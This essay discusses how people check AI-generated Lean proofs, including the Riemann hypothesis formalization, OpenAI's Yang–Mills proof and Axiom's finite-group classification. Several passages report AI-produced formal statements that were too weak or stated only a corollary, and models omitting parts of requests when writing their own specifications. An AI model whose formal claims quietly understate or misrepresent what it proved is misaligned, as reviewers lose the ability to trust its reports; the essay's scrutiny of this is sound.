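#### One wrong letter

A mistake in a formal statement can make it too strong or too weak. Xena gives an example of a statement that is too strong, an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. The attempt gives *a*, *b* and *c* the type `ℕ`, which also allows 0. It compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because no valid proof exists.

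A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose somebody had written `n : ℂ` instead of `n : ℕ` in the third clause of the Riemann hypothesis. Every complex number equals −2(*n* + 1) for some complex *n*, so the clause would exclude every *s* and leave nothing to prove. A proof of a few lines would compile, use only standard axioms and pass every independent checker, and only somebody who read the statement would notice the mistake.

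#### The definitions underneath

The reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is really the zeta function. Its definition in Mathlib is technical, but the reader can rely on two proved facts about the function instead. It equals the infinite sum when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. The developer who added the formal statement to Mathlib, "just for fun" and years before the proof, proved both in the same change. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, and the statement excludes that point.

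So the two facts are a complete test of the definition. They depend on other definitions, such as those of complex numbers and derivatives, but thousands of other theorems in Mathlib use these too, so someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) also used this part of the library to prove a classic theorem about primes.

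Mathematicians therefore had to check only the two-line statement and the definitions it uses, without reading any of the 17 million lines of proof. Other people had written the statement years earlier, so it was also independent of the proof. In *SWE-Proof*, by contrast, models that wrote their own specifications often left out part of the request.

No amount of testing could have replaced the proof. Computers had already found more than ten trillion zeros, all with a real part of one half, but a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. For example, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below *x* overestimates it for every *x* anyone has checked. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula underestimates it for some larger *x*, and the first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶.

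### A shorter proof and an unfinished explanation

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000. The compact edition is less than a two-hundredth the size of the original proof. A team that cut a working program that much would expect months of regressions. Because the theorem statements were identical to the originals, nobody had to reread them and checking could start at once. By the next day, all six checkers in Rubinstein's run had accepted the compact edition.

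At 500 lines an hour, a person could read the compact edition in about four weeks without necessarily understanding it. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI models. The 22 November version has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other claims in the language of traditional number theory, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof leaves no real doubt that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and to use the ideas elsewhere. For that they need what Naur calls a theory of the program, which they are still building.

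### Yang–Mills: judging what the theorem says

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof whose statement was much harder to judge. It concerns a type of theory that the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts. Theories of this type describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, among other things. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's AI-generated proof establishes this for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter.

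Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They also had to compare the Lean version with the informal account of the proof.

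By 25 November they had found two shortcomings that a proof checker could not have detected. The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

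A theorem of this kind can be too weak, as a simplified example shows. Physicists have general axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy. It is easy to prove that some theory satisfies them, because a theory of particles that don't interact does. The theorem also has to specify that the theory is Yang–Mills, and deciding which properties are enough to do so takes knowledge of the physics.

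In this case, OpenAI had supplied both the proof and the first version of the statement. The committee needed weeks, but the Lean community certified the Riemann proof in a day, even though it was 17 million lines long. The time people need depends mainly on how hard it is to judge the statement and its definitions.

Those definitions can be very long. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that theorem says, and Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. In Xena's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.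 The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because the theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because adding extra groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the announced result. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code compiled could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

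### What ordinary software lacks

Most programs have nothing like Mathlib's two lines. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. The post is jokingly set out as a mathematics paper, with a theorem that such a program exists and a definition of one as any program that passes RealWorld's two official test suites. Lean checks proofs of a few of the website's properties whenever the code builds, but for the website as a whole, "correct" still means that it passes the tests.

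A shorter specification would need agreed definitions to build on. Mathlib has nearly two million lines of formal mathematics, according to Lean's website, and specialists have spent years reviewing it. No comparable library defines a discount, an invoice or a customer, and two shops may well want different definitions.

Speed matters to a program's users too. A proof doesn't need to run repeatedly, and a theorem is equally true whether a checker takes three minutes or five hours to confirm it, so the Riemann proof can't fail by being slow, as the SQLite rewrite did.

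Unlike a proof, a database also depends on disks, networks and clocks. A formal specification of one would therefore have to rest on assumptions that no proof checker can confirm, such as how disks behave when the power fails.
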